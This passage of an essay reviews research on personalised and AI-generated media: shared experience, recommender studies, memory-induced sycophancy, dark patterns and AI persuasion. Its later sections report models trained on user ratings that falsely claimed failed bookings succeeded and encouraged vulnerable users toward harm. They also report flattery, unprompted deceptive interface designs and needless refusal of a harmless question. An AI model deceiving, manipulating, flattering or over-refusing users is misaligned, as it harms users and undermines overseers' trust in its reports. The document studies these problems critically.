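The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) considered a similar offer in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank believing that it was all really happening. Nozick thought that people would refuse, because they care about more than how their lives feel. They want to actually write the novel, and they want contact with a reality that people didn't construct.

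In 1989, Nozick wrote that one distressing thing about the experience machine is that "you are alone in your particular illusion". He thought it might be less objectionable if everyone shared one illusion, but that people want both "the actuality and the sharing". By this standard, two people in one of Yampolskiy's universes would share an experience, but it would not be real. Yampolskiy also suggests making users forget that they are in a simulation, as users of Nozick's machine do.

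Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84% and 71% in two studies. Critics doubt that this shows a love of reality. In a survey reported in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) reversed the question, telling people that their present life was a simulation and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version, only 13% did. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) restates the case against Nozick.

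The 13% is less striking given that the real life offered in that version was in a maximum-security prison. In other versions, about half chose to leave. That is well below 84%, so status quo bias probably explains part of the usual refusal, but it can't explain why so many people would give up the only life they had known.

De Brigard's question did not specify whether the other people in the simulation were real, so the answers provide little evidence about isolation. In another study, one philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as failures to follow the rules, because Nozick had asked readers to set aside their duties to others. But they are more relevant to isolation than De Brigard's results, because they suggest that some people refuse the machine because of the people they would leave behind.

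Generated media are much weaker than Nozick's experience machine. Someone watching a generated series knows that it is fiction and can stop it to have dinner with real people, and Nozick accepted that even the machine's pleasures might be fine "in limited doses". His objection applies more strongly to messages rewritten by an assistant. A man who enjoys his sister's affectionate emails wants her to feel that affection, but the assistant may have added it.

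### Private experience without private media

Sarkar also argues that private experience is worth protecting because people need it to become individuals. Sarkar quotes Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of social media: "You have to be somebody before you can share yourself." If everyone had the same experiences, nobody would have much to add to a conversation.

But media made for many people can also provide a private experience. Someone who reads a library book alone forms her own view of it, even though thousands of others can read the same book. Sarkar also draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who held that a "good-enough mother" succeeds partly because she sometimes fails to anticipate what her child needs. The child has to cope, and develops a sense of being a separate person. Media that anticipated everything a person needed would not require them to cope in this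 way.

Sarkar considers whether a system could add difficulty on purpose, and sees advantages in adjusting that difficulty to what a person can handle. However, such difficulty might not replace the experience of meeting someone with a will of their own. The need for private experience is therefore a good reason to protect time alone, but a rather poor reason to fill it with personalized media.

### When isolation would follow

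Whether people become isolated depends partly on how much personalisation changes the content they see, rather than just its appearance. Reading messages rewritten for each recipient for an hour might do more harm than using a screen with personalised colours for a whole day.

The time that private media take up matters as well, and the effect on strangers is larger than one might expect. If two people each see $m$ items, chosen at random from $N$ that are open to everyone, the average number they have in common is

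$$\frac{m^2}{N}.$$

If two people each read ten articles chosen at random from the same 100, they have an average of one article in common. If a model generates half of each person's ten articles privately, the number of public articles each person reads, $m$, falls to 5 and the average falls to 0.25, so halving the public part of their reading leaves them with a quarter as much in common. If nine of the ten are private, the average falls to 0.01.

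Friends don't choose what to watch at random, however. Two people who spend nine-tenths of their evenings on private media can agree to watch the same programme in the remaining tenth, which gives them something to discuss. Private media would probably reduce what strangers have in common long before friends ran out of things to talk about.

Whether generated media isolates people also depends on whether they can share it. A viewer can send others a generated film if the system lets her save it, but if a page disappears when the session ends or changes whenever someone opens it, she can't share the version she saw. The woman in Sarkar's story could have gone to the dinner and shown the others an episode of her detective series, if the system had kept a copy and they were willing to watch something made for her.

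## Has personalisation reduced what people have in common?

Companies have personalised music, shopping and news for more than twenty years, long enough for researchers to check whether people who use these systems end up with less in common. Researchers have found both increases and decreases in what people have in common, partly because the phrase can mean several things.

### What to measure

Critics of personalisation worry that people will consume fewer of the same things, stop agreeing on facts, and split into groups that are more hostile to one another. These can change separately. Two brothers who read the same newspaper every morning may still despise each other's party. Strangers may also agree about who won the last election without ever having read the same article.

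A simple measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that both people have seen by the number that at least one of them has seen:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose Priya and Leo each listen to five podcasts in a month, and two are the same. Between them they have heard eight, so the index is 2/8, or 0.25. The next month each listens to ten, and four are the same. The index is still 0.25 (4/16), although they have twice as many podcasts to talk about. Another measure is the share of pairs of people in a population who have at least one item in common, which tends to rise as people consume more.

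### A music recommender that gave listeners more in common

*Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) studied an add-on for Apple's iTunes music player. The add-on suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing and recorded every song users added to their libraries. It also collected the dates of songs they had added before installing it, so the researchers could compare the same people with and without recommendations. They followed 858 people who installed it in March 2007 and a matched group of 858 who installed it in May or later.

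The researchers counted the pairs of people who had added at least one artist in common:

| Group | January–February | March–April |
|---|---|---|
| People who installed the add-on in March | 24% | 46% |
| The same people, with the number of songs held equal | 24% | 35% |
| People who had not installed it yet | 20% | 20% |

The overlap rose for two reasons. First, people added more music, 173,088 songs in the second period compared with 97,226 in the first, which gave any two of them more chances to match. Hosanagar and colleagues removed this volume effect by drawing a random sample of the later songs, no larger than the earlier total. The overlap still rose, because people had also moved towards a more similar mix of artists. This taste effect, which the researchers call the product-mix effect, accounted for about 44% of the rise relative to the comparison group, and volume accounted for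 the rest.

The add-on achieved this while its users spread their additions over many more artists than before, and more evenly, so it wasn't sending everyone to the same few stars. Presumably it sometimes led two people who started from different artists to the same third one.

This is good evidence that personalisation need not reduce what people have in common, but the overlap remained small. The average user added about 200 songs in the second period, and one shared artist was enough for a pair to count as overlapping. A stricter measure compared the whole mix of artists, with 1 meaning that two people had nothing in common. The average fell only from 0.990 to 0.984. People also chose when to install the add-on, and some may have done so because they were already becoming keener on music. Matching users on past behaviour can't rule that out.

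### A podcast recommender that made listeners less alike

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment that Spotify ran in 2019 with 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try". For some, a model picked the ten based on their music listening. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

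Holtz and colleagues found that personal suggestions raised the number of podcasts played by 28.9% and made listeners differ more in the categories they played, such as comedy or true crime. Their measure of these differences rose by about 6% overall, and by 14% for podcasts started from the app's home page, where the suggestions appeared. Each listener's range of categories was about 11.5% narrower.

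The variety in what each person consumes can increase while the differences between people shrink. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender gets all four to consume both A and B, each has more variety than before, but they all consume the same items. On Spotify the opposite happened, with less variety for each person and more difference between people.

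The podcast and music results may differ partly because of what people would have used without personal recommendations. On Spotify, the recommendations replaced a list of popular podcasts that thousands of similar people would otherwise have seen. In the iTunes study, they added to the music people had found for themselves, and few pairs of people had much in common to begin with. The studies also used different measures, and Spotify listeners could differ more in the categories they chose and still have some podcasts in common. Still, the comparison suggests that a personalised guide to Lisbon would reduce common ground more if it replaced a guidebook that everyone reads than if it replaced an evening of searching obscure blogs.

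Shared media were sometimes less uniform than the contrast with personalised media implies. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's music streaming with the playlists of popular French radio stations. The stations usually repeated songs more than the streaming users did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. The study also found that algorithms and human editors could push listeners in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener.

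### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Overlap in music is weak evidence about political hostility, which researchers have studied mainly on social media. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began by measuring what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that leaned the same way politically, and 14.7% from ones that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

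The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers. For three months around the presidential election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of one group. These sources made up 36.2% of what that group saw, compared with 53.7% for the others. In surveys, the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which would be 2.4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points.

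*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion experiment that replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. After three months, their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party had not changed significantly. A third experiment reduced the number of reshared posts, and that did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

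These are strong experiments, but they test a narrower claim than critics of personalisation make. They changed the feeds of some volunteers while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before, so they cannot show how the country changed when everyone's feed became personal. Three months is also a short time to undo the effects of years of use. People shown fewer like-minded posts mostly saw more from politically neutral sources, with only a modest increase from the other side.

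The newest-first feed was also personal, since it depended on whom each person followed. None of the experiments compared a personal feed with one that was the same for everyone, or measured how much any two people had seen in common.

Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research. The academics had the final say over the analysis, took no payment from Meta, and had an agreement that it could not block publication. But in 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election to reduce misinformation. The volunteers with newest-first feeds were therefore compared with people whose feeds contained less misinformation than usual, so the result is a poor guide to how the ordinary algorithm affects people at other times.

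A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect on hostility. Piccardi and colleagues ran it during the 2024 presidential campaign and reported it in 2025. Their browser extension used a language model to spot posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and for ten days it moved those posts up or down the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

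This finding can be reconciled with the Facebook results because the two experiments selected posts differently. Nyhan and colleagues selected them by who had shared them, and people who share a user's politics mostly post about other things. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts that were hostile. The Facebook experiment might also have been unable to rule out an effect as small as two points. So feeds can affect how people feel about each other, but the tone of the posts may matter more than whether people see the same ones.

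### Do chatbots tell different people different facts?

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so it could give each person different facts. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as abortion access and the trade deficit. They repeated each request for 100 invented Americans, adding each person's age, sex, occupation and other details to the prompt. They then scored by computer how similar the answers were in meaning. The average was 0.86, where 1 means identical, and models ranged from 0.67 to 0.91.

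Because a model's answers vary even for the same person, the researchers also put one question to each model 100 times for one invented person. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than repeated answers to one person. But when the researchers used the Jaccard index to compare which organisations, places and other names the answers mentioned, this was true of only 14 models. The models seem to have changed the emphasis of their answers more than the facts in them.

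For example, when asked whether the US-Mexico border is secure, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max opened some answers with facts about enforcement and others with facts about geography. People who got the enforcement version were 39 years old on average, and those who got the geography version were 21. Both versions could be accurate and still leave two people with different ideas of what the question was about.

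The evidence that the models were responding to the person is weaker than the count of 20 suggests. The repeated question covered only genetically modified food, and answers on that topic were also more consistent than average in the main experiment, so some of the gap may come from the topic. The details in the prompt also obviously invited the models to tailor their answers, which an ordinary user might not do.

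*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used questions with a single correct answer, so any effect of the user's identity was clearly a fault. When an irrelevant description of the user was added, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 88% to 60%, and it often refused to answer. In one case, a model refused to answer when a self-described safecracker asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli (Greece). The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost unaffected on the same questions, at 93% and 92%.

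Its accuracy on harder questions fell from 32% to 15% when the description presented the user as credulous, and to 16% when it presented the user as sceptical. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by such descriptions.

### Does memory make a chatbot agree with its user?

A chatbot with memory may already have a record of what a user believes when they ask a question. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They passed each conversation to one of three commercial memory tools, which saved short notes about it. They then asked a model the question the user had been wrong about, and counted how often it replaced a correct answer with the user's wrong one.

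When GPT-5.2 had the full conversation, it did this for 1.1% of science and medical questions. With notes from the memory tools, the rate was between 2.6% and 3.7%. On moral questions, chosen because people largely agree about the answer, the rate rose from 5.7% to between 18% and 41%. The notes tended to record what the user had said and leave out the assistant's objections, so a mistaken opinion could come back later without the correction.

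Memory could also improve answers. When the simulated user had been right, the notes led the model to correct between 72% and 87% of its initially wrong answers to moral questions. If the user had accepted a correction during the conversation, the notes usually reflected that, and the model rarely repeated the mistake. Memory seems to pull answers towards what a person has said they believe, whether or not it is true. Two people with opposite beliefs could therefore get answers that differ more than they would without memory.

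The conversations were artificial, and each concerned the exact question the model would later be asked. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full history or a short profile drawn from it, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

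Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30% of its answers when it had no history. Adding a profile raised that rate by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. So the problem is common but not inevitable, and a company that tests for it can probably reduce it.

Political explanations changed less. Students rated how closely explanations of policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes matched their own views, and the full history made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model could infer a student's politics from the conversations, and then by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Many students had never discussed anything that revealed their politics. A system connected to someone's email for years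 would have more evidence of their politics.

Agreeable answers can push people further apart even when the answers are similar. Suppose two flatmates quarrel about the washing-up, and each consults an assistant. Each is told that their frustration is understandable and that they did nothing wrong. The two answers could be almost identical, so a measure of similarity would not reveal a problem, but the flatmates would be further from agreeing about whose turn it was.

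### Different items that are much alike

Homogenisation is the tendency of people who use the same AI models to receive or produce similar things. It can happen at the same time as the move to private media that people worry about, though the two seem to contradict each other.

Suppose two parents each ask a model for a bedtime story. One gets a lighthouse, a storm, a lost dog and a kind stranger. The other gets a lighthouse, a storm, a lost key and a kind stranger. If each story counts as one item, the parents share no items and their Jaccard index is 0. If each plot element counts as an item, they share three of the five distinct elements and the index is 0.6. Both stories are new, but they came from a model that tends to reuse the same plot elements.

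Generated layouts can also be alike. In the trial of Maru, they were alike when the system stored no rules about how its users organised information. Storing such rules made the layouts more varied, so personalisation can counteract homogenisation as well as hide it.

Writing assistants can also make people's work more alike. In an experiment reported by Agarwal and colleagues in 2025, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Sarkar cites such work as evidence that writing with AI "diminishes cultural nuances". People who accept suggestions see only their own text, so they may not notice that many other people's writing is changing in the same way.

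Similar experiences give people some of what shared experience does. Two parents who have read many lighthouse stories will have similar expectations of a story, which may help them understand each other. But they read different stories, so neither can ask what the other thought of the ending. Neither knows that the other has read something similar, so they can't take it for granted in conversation. If everyone read slightly different versions of much the same thing, a society could lose both variety and common ground.

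### From recommenders to generated interfaces

The encouraging result from iTunes depended on a common catalogue. People who added more songs had more in common because others could find the same songs. If a model composes each person's music, listening to more of it adds nothing to what they share. If it replaces time spent on public music, the volume effect reverses and people have less in common. The taste effect could still lead two listeners towards the same style, but not to the same song. A service could restore the overlap by saving the music it generates and recommending the best of it to other people.

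Other findings about recommenders apply better to generated interfaces. The Spotify experiment suggests looking at what a personalised product replaces, whether that product is a list of podcasts or a generated guidebook. The Facebook experiments give reason not to assume that changing what people see will soon change what they think of one another. But even on Facebook, two people with quite different feeds could still come across the same post and argue about it.

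Generated interfaces also vary in how much they leave their users in common. Two people who see different generated pages about a bus route still get the same timetable if both pages are accurate. The studies of chatbots suggest that models usually give different people the same facts of this kind. They are less reliable when the system has stored a user's opinion, or when someone asks whether they behaved badly.

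Researchers have yet to compare what long-term users of media generated for one person still share. The main products are barely a year old, too new for a study of several years' use. Such a study would need to assign whole groups of friends or colleagues at random, because overlap depends on what both people in a pair have seen, and changing one person's media reveals little about a group in which everyone's has changed. Some groups would get media generated for each member, some would get media generated once for the whole group, and others would keep their ordinary media. After a year or more, researchers could test which references the members of each group share, whether they agree on the facts of a local issue, how well they carry out a joint task and how they feel about people who disagree with them. The groups that shared their generated media would show whether any loss came from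 the media being artificial or from nobody else having seen them.

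## Can a personalised interface manipulate its user?

A system that has learned what someone likes, fears and overlooks can use this to help or steer them, and they may not be able to tell which it is doing. For example, two people with different interfaces could agree on every fact about Lisbon, and one could still pay for a hotel room she didn't need because of how her interface presented it.

### What counts as manipulation

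*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person doesn't notice it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

Suppose the traveller who avoids stairs is booking a room. The hotel persuades her if it gives her a reason she can weigh, such as that the ground-floor room costs €15 more and has no steps. It coerces her if it leaves her no reasonable alternative. In both cases she can see what the hotel is doing. If it falsely tells her the lift is broken, it deceives her, which Susser and colleagues count as one form of manipulation. The hotel can also manipulate her without saying anything false. If its system has learned that she books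 hastily when worried, and displays a countdown clock for that reason, it exploits a weakness she may not know she has.

Defaults are harder to classify. The booking page might open with the step-free room or an €18 breakfast already selected. Susser and colleagues judge such nudges by whether they are hidden, and whether they exploit a weakness or correct one. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may well be manipulating its customers, even if the benefit justifies it. The traveller would probably be glad to learn why the page had selected the step-free room, whereas the breakfast earns the hotel extra money mainly from people who don't notice it.

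Generated interfaces fit the secrecy and intention parts of this definition awkwardly. A cancellation page that openly reproaches a customer for leaving uses guilt and gives no reason to stay. Susser and colleagues would call this a failed attempt at covert influence, which seems strained when the page isn't trying to hide anything. The definition also requires intention, but a system trained to win approval can find someone's weak spot without anybody having meant it to. It seems better to count as manipulation any influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and to treat secrecy as something that makes it harder to resist.

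### What an interface adds to words

An interface can influence people without giving them an argument they could answer or stop reading, because it determines which options exist, the order in which they appear and how much effort it takes to refuse. Suppose a man wants to cancel a subscription. The company could give him a button for pausing it but none for ending it, put "Keep my discount" in large green type above a small grey "Continue to cancel", or make him click through five pages. Any of these may lead him to give up.

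People rarely notice when an interface leaves out an option. Kim and colleagues observe in *Elicitive User Interfaces* that a generated interface also shapes whether users can recognise and express what they might want differently. Building screens from a fixed library of components would prevent some tricks, such as a close button that doesn't close anything, but a model could still leave out a component the user needed.

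A company with a fixed website has to use much the same tricks on everybody. If it can generate the page for each customer, it can add five extra clicks for one who is short of time and show an expiring discount to one who hates losing a bargain. Susser and colleagues describe digital platforms as choice environments that companies configure in real time using what they know about each person. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or overwhelmed. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

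Susser and colleagues also argue that people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it, which helps to hide its influence. A page that changes every time should attract more attention, but a user who hasn't seen it before can't tell from memory whether the cancel button has been moved.

Deceptive designs, or dark patterns, are interfaces that trick or pressure people. Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), deceptive designs steered people in 31% of tasks on average and AI agents in more than 70%, so having an agent handle a cancellation might not help.

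### How a system can gain by changing its user

A company doesn't have to plan any of this. Developers usually train AI systems as if a person's preferences were fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption and let the system's own actions change what the person approves of. In simplified form, a system that maximises approval as the person gives it, moment by moment, maximises

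$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_t}(a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the screen the system shows in period $t$, and $H$ is the number of periods. The symbol $\theta_t$ stands for the person's state of mind in that period, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ is how much they approve of the screen in that state.

Suppose there are two periods and two screens. The neutral screen only answers the user's question. The habit-forming screen also shows a stream of short clips, which the user finds slightly annoying at first but comes to expect.

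| Screen | Approval in period 1 | Approval in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Habit-forming | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that maximises total approval picks the habit-forming screen, even though by the user's original preferences that screen is worth only 0.4 each time, or 0.8 in all, which is less than the neutral one. The gain comes entirely from the change in the user. Training favours whichever sequence of screens earns the most approval, and habits are not part of the calculation.

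The result doesn't require much foresight. If the system gives the second period a weight of $\gamma$ relative to the first, it picks the habit-forming screen whenever

$$0.4 + 0.9\gamma > 0.5 + 0.5\gamma, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > 0.25.$$

A system that ignored the second period would pick the neutral screen, but Carroll and colleagues show that making systems short-sighted doesn't always avoid the problem. Planning further ahead creates some incentives to influence people and removes others. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust next month, so a short-sighted system favours it and one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding such clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

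The mechanism affects some personalised interfaces more than others. Peng and colleagues' system learns a person's taste from eight choices and then applies it, so it has no incentive to change that taste. The incentive arises when a company keeps training its system on approval, clicks or renewals from people its earlier screens have already affected. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time already have this kind of objective.

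### Whose preferences should count?

By the second period, the user does like the habit-forming screen, and it isn't obvious that anyone else should overrule them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her original instruction or her new one.

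The two screens show how much depends on the choice. In the table below, the changed user would rate the habit-forming screen 0.9 in both periods, and the neutral screen counts as leaving the person alone.

| Whose judgement counts | Neutral | Habit-forming | Trouble with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | 1.0 | 1.3 | It rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | 1.0 | 1.8 | It rewards this even more |
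| The person's at the start | 1.0 | 0.8 | It holds people to preferences they have outgrown |
| Every version of the person, who must all do at least as well as if left alone | Allowed | Ruled out | It also rules out many changes worth making |

Deferring to the original preferences can go badly wrong, even though it may look safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

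They compare eight rules in all, including one based on how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. Each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The numbers alone can't show whether influence is manipulative, because the same numbers can describe different situations. For example, a beginner might rate practising the piano at 0.4 and a year later rate it at 0.9, while rating television at 0.5 throughout, and few people would call the piano teacher's influence manipulation.

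The relevant difference between the piano and the stream of clips must therefore be how the change came about. The beginner knows that practice will change what she enjoys, and may have taken lessons for that reason. The person with the clips never agreed to acquire a habit. Later preferences deserve more authority when the person could have foreseen the change and refused it, which is close to how Susser and colleagues judge nudges. In Alice's case, the assistant could remind her of her earlier instruction and then let her decide. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage, without a theory, to help friends who change their minds.

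### What training on approval has produced

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the incentive affects a model's behaviour. The researchers took a small language model from Meta that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the tool for booking users' tickets failed, and users who learned of the error tended to give bad ratings. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage simulated users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, because they rewarded encouragement.

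Real users differ, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with the vast majority. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case, this stopped the false reports of success, but the model being trained then began to steer people away from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour would be harder to catch.

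The users were artificial, and the researchers had designed some of them to be exploitable. Evidence from real users followed within months, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update flattered users in general rather than manipulating a vulnerable few, and people could recognise the flattery partly because so many of them received it. If it had flattered only 2% of users, they might have taken longer to find one another.

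### Deceptive designs in generated pages

Generated pages can also contain deceptive designs because the model learned from existing websites, many of which have them. Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to make pages for an imaginary online shop with ChatGPT and adjust them towards a business goal, such as selling more. All 20 sites contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT gave no warnings, and only four participants voiced concern about the results.

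In a larger test, *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models generate 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as carts, search panels and cancellation pages. Four people with a background in interaction design checked the parts and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. The rate was 100% for banners announcing deals, 82% for membership cancellation pages and 6% for search panels. Some cancellation pages only let users pause their membership, and some shopping carts had no way to remove an item.

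When the instructions didn't mention anyone's interests, about 53% of the parts contained a deceptive design. Instructions to pursue goals such as maximising sales raised this to about 68%, and instructions to follow good design principles for users lowered it only to 47%. In a follow-up study, instructions that referred to human values worked best.

These rates depend on a broad definition. Chen and colleagues counted buttons whose bright colours the model had chosen to encourage action, and these made up about a fifth of their cases. Many people would call that ordinary design. They also counted sign-up forms that lacked a privacy policy, although a complete site might have one elsewhere. But a cart that won't let users remove items is bad on any definition, and a shop owner who asked the model for a cart might not notice the problem until customers complained.

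The models also tended to produce different kinds of deceptive design from human designers. On human-made shopping sites, 91% of the deceptive designs used social pressure and common biases, such as through low-stock warnings. In the generated parts, 63% used presentation, such as colour or hidden information. A tool built to detect the tricks common on human-made sites might therefore miss many of those in generated parts.

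None of these pages was personalised. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) argues that systems which learn from a user's behaviour make deceptive designs more influential and harder to ignore. This is plausible, but the tests by Krauß and Chen show only that models can produce deceptive pages, even when nobody asks for deception.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

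Researchers have mostly tested personalised influence with text rather than whole interfaces. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use this information astutely.

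When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, the odds that they would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who had none. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a person, a difference that could have been chance.

The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, although people often quote it that way. Isolating that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The paper originally reported that difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, replaced the result after finding a calculation error. In the corrected result, personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with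 a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% ($P = 0.07$). The trial is therefore compatible with either a large effect of personal data or no effect.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect far more precisely. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the models' arguments, such as telling a model what the person already thought and why. On average, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and never more than 1 point.

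Evidence mattered more. A model told only to be persuasive moved people's views by 8.3 points, and one told to offer facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Offering sound evidence is persuasion, not manipulation. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

After the correction, the two trials hardly conflict, since a small benefit from personal data lies well within the range that Salvi and colleagues found. If a real difference remains, the trials' designs may explain it. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so a lot may have depended on picking the right argument for the person. The models in the larger trial could present much more evidence, sometimes making more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation. Their conversations also averaged seven turns, so even a model without a profile had a chance to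 learn what the person cared about and respond to it.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personal data may help more in a dialogue than in a single message. That might explain other disagreements in the literature, but it doesn't explain why these two trials disagree, because both used dialogue.

Few other studies have tested the question directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one that explicitly used personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments with charity appeals. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one experiment, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A system that acts on an outdated or mistaken profile may therefore lose influence. How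 people feel about a chatbot can also be a misleading measure of its influence on what they do. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they donated.

*Vibe Interventions* (2026), a controlled study of generated interfaces meant to help people change their own behaviour, comes closer to testing a whole interface. It concluded that current systems do not yet fully support such change, and that letting users keep revising an interface may make the outcome worse. These interfaces were meant to help people make changes they wanted, which ought to be easier than getting them to do something they didn't want to do.

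The evidence gives little support to the idea that an AI that knows a few personal facts about people can talk them into anything. It is less informative about a system that has years of someone's email, a record of what has persuaded them before, and control of the screen.

### Selling through an assistant

The clearest evidence that an AI system can steer real choices comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

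| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

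The accuracy column gives the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, and counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

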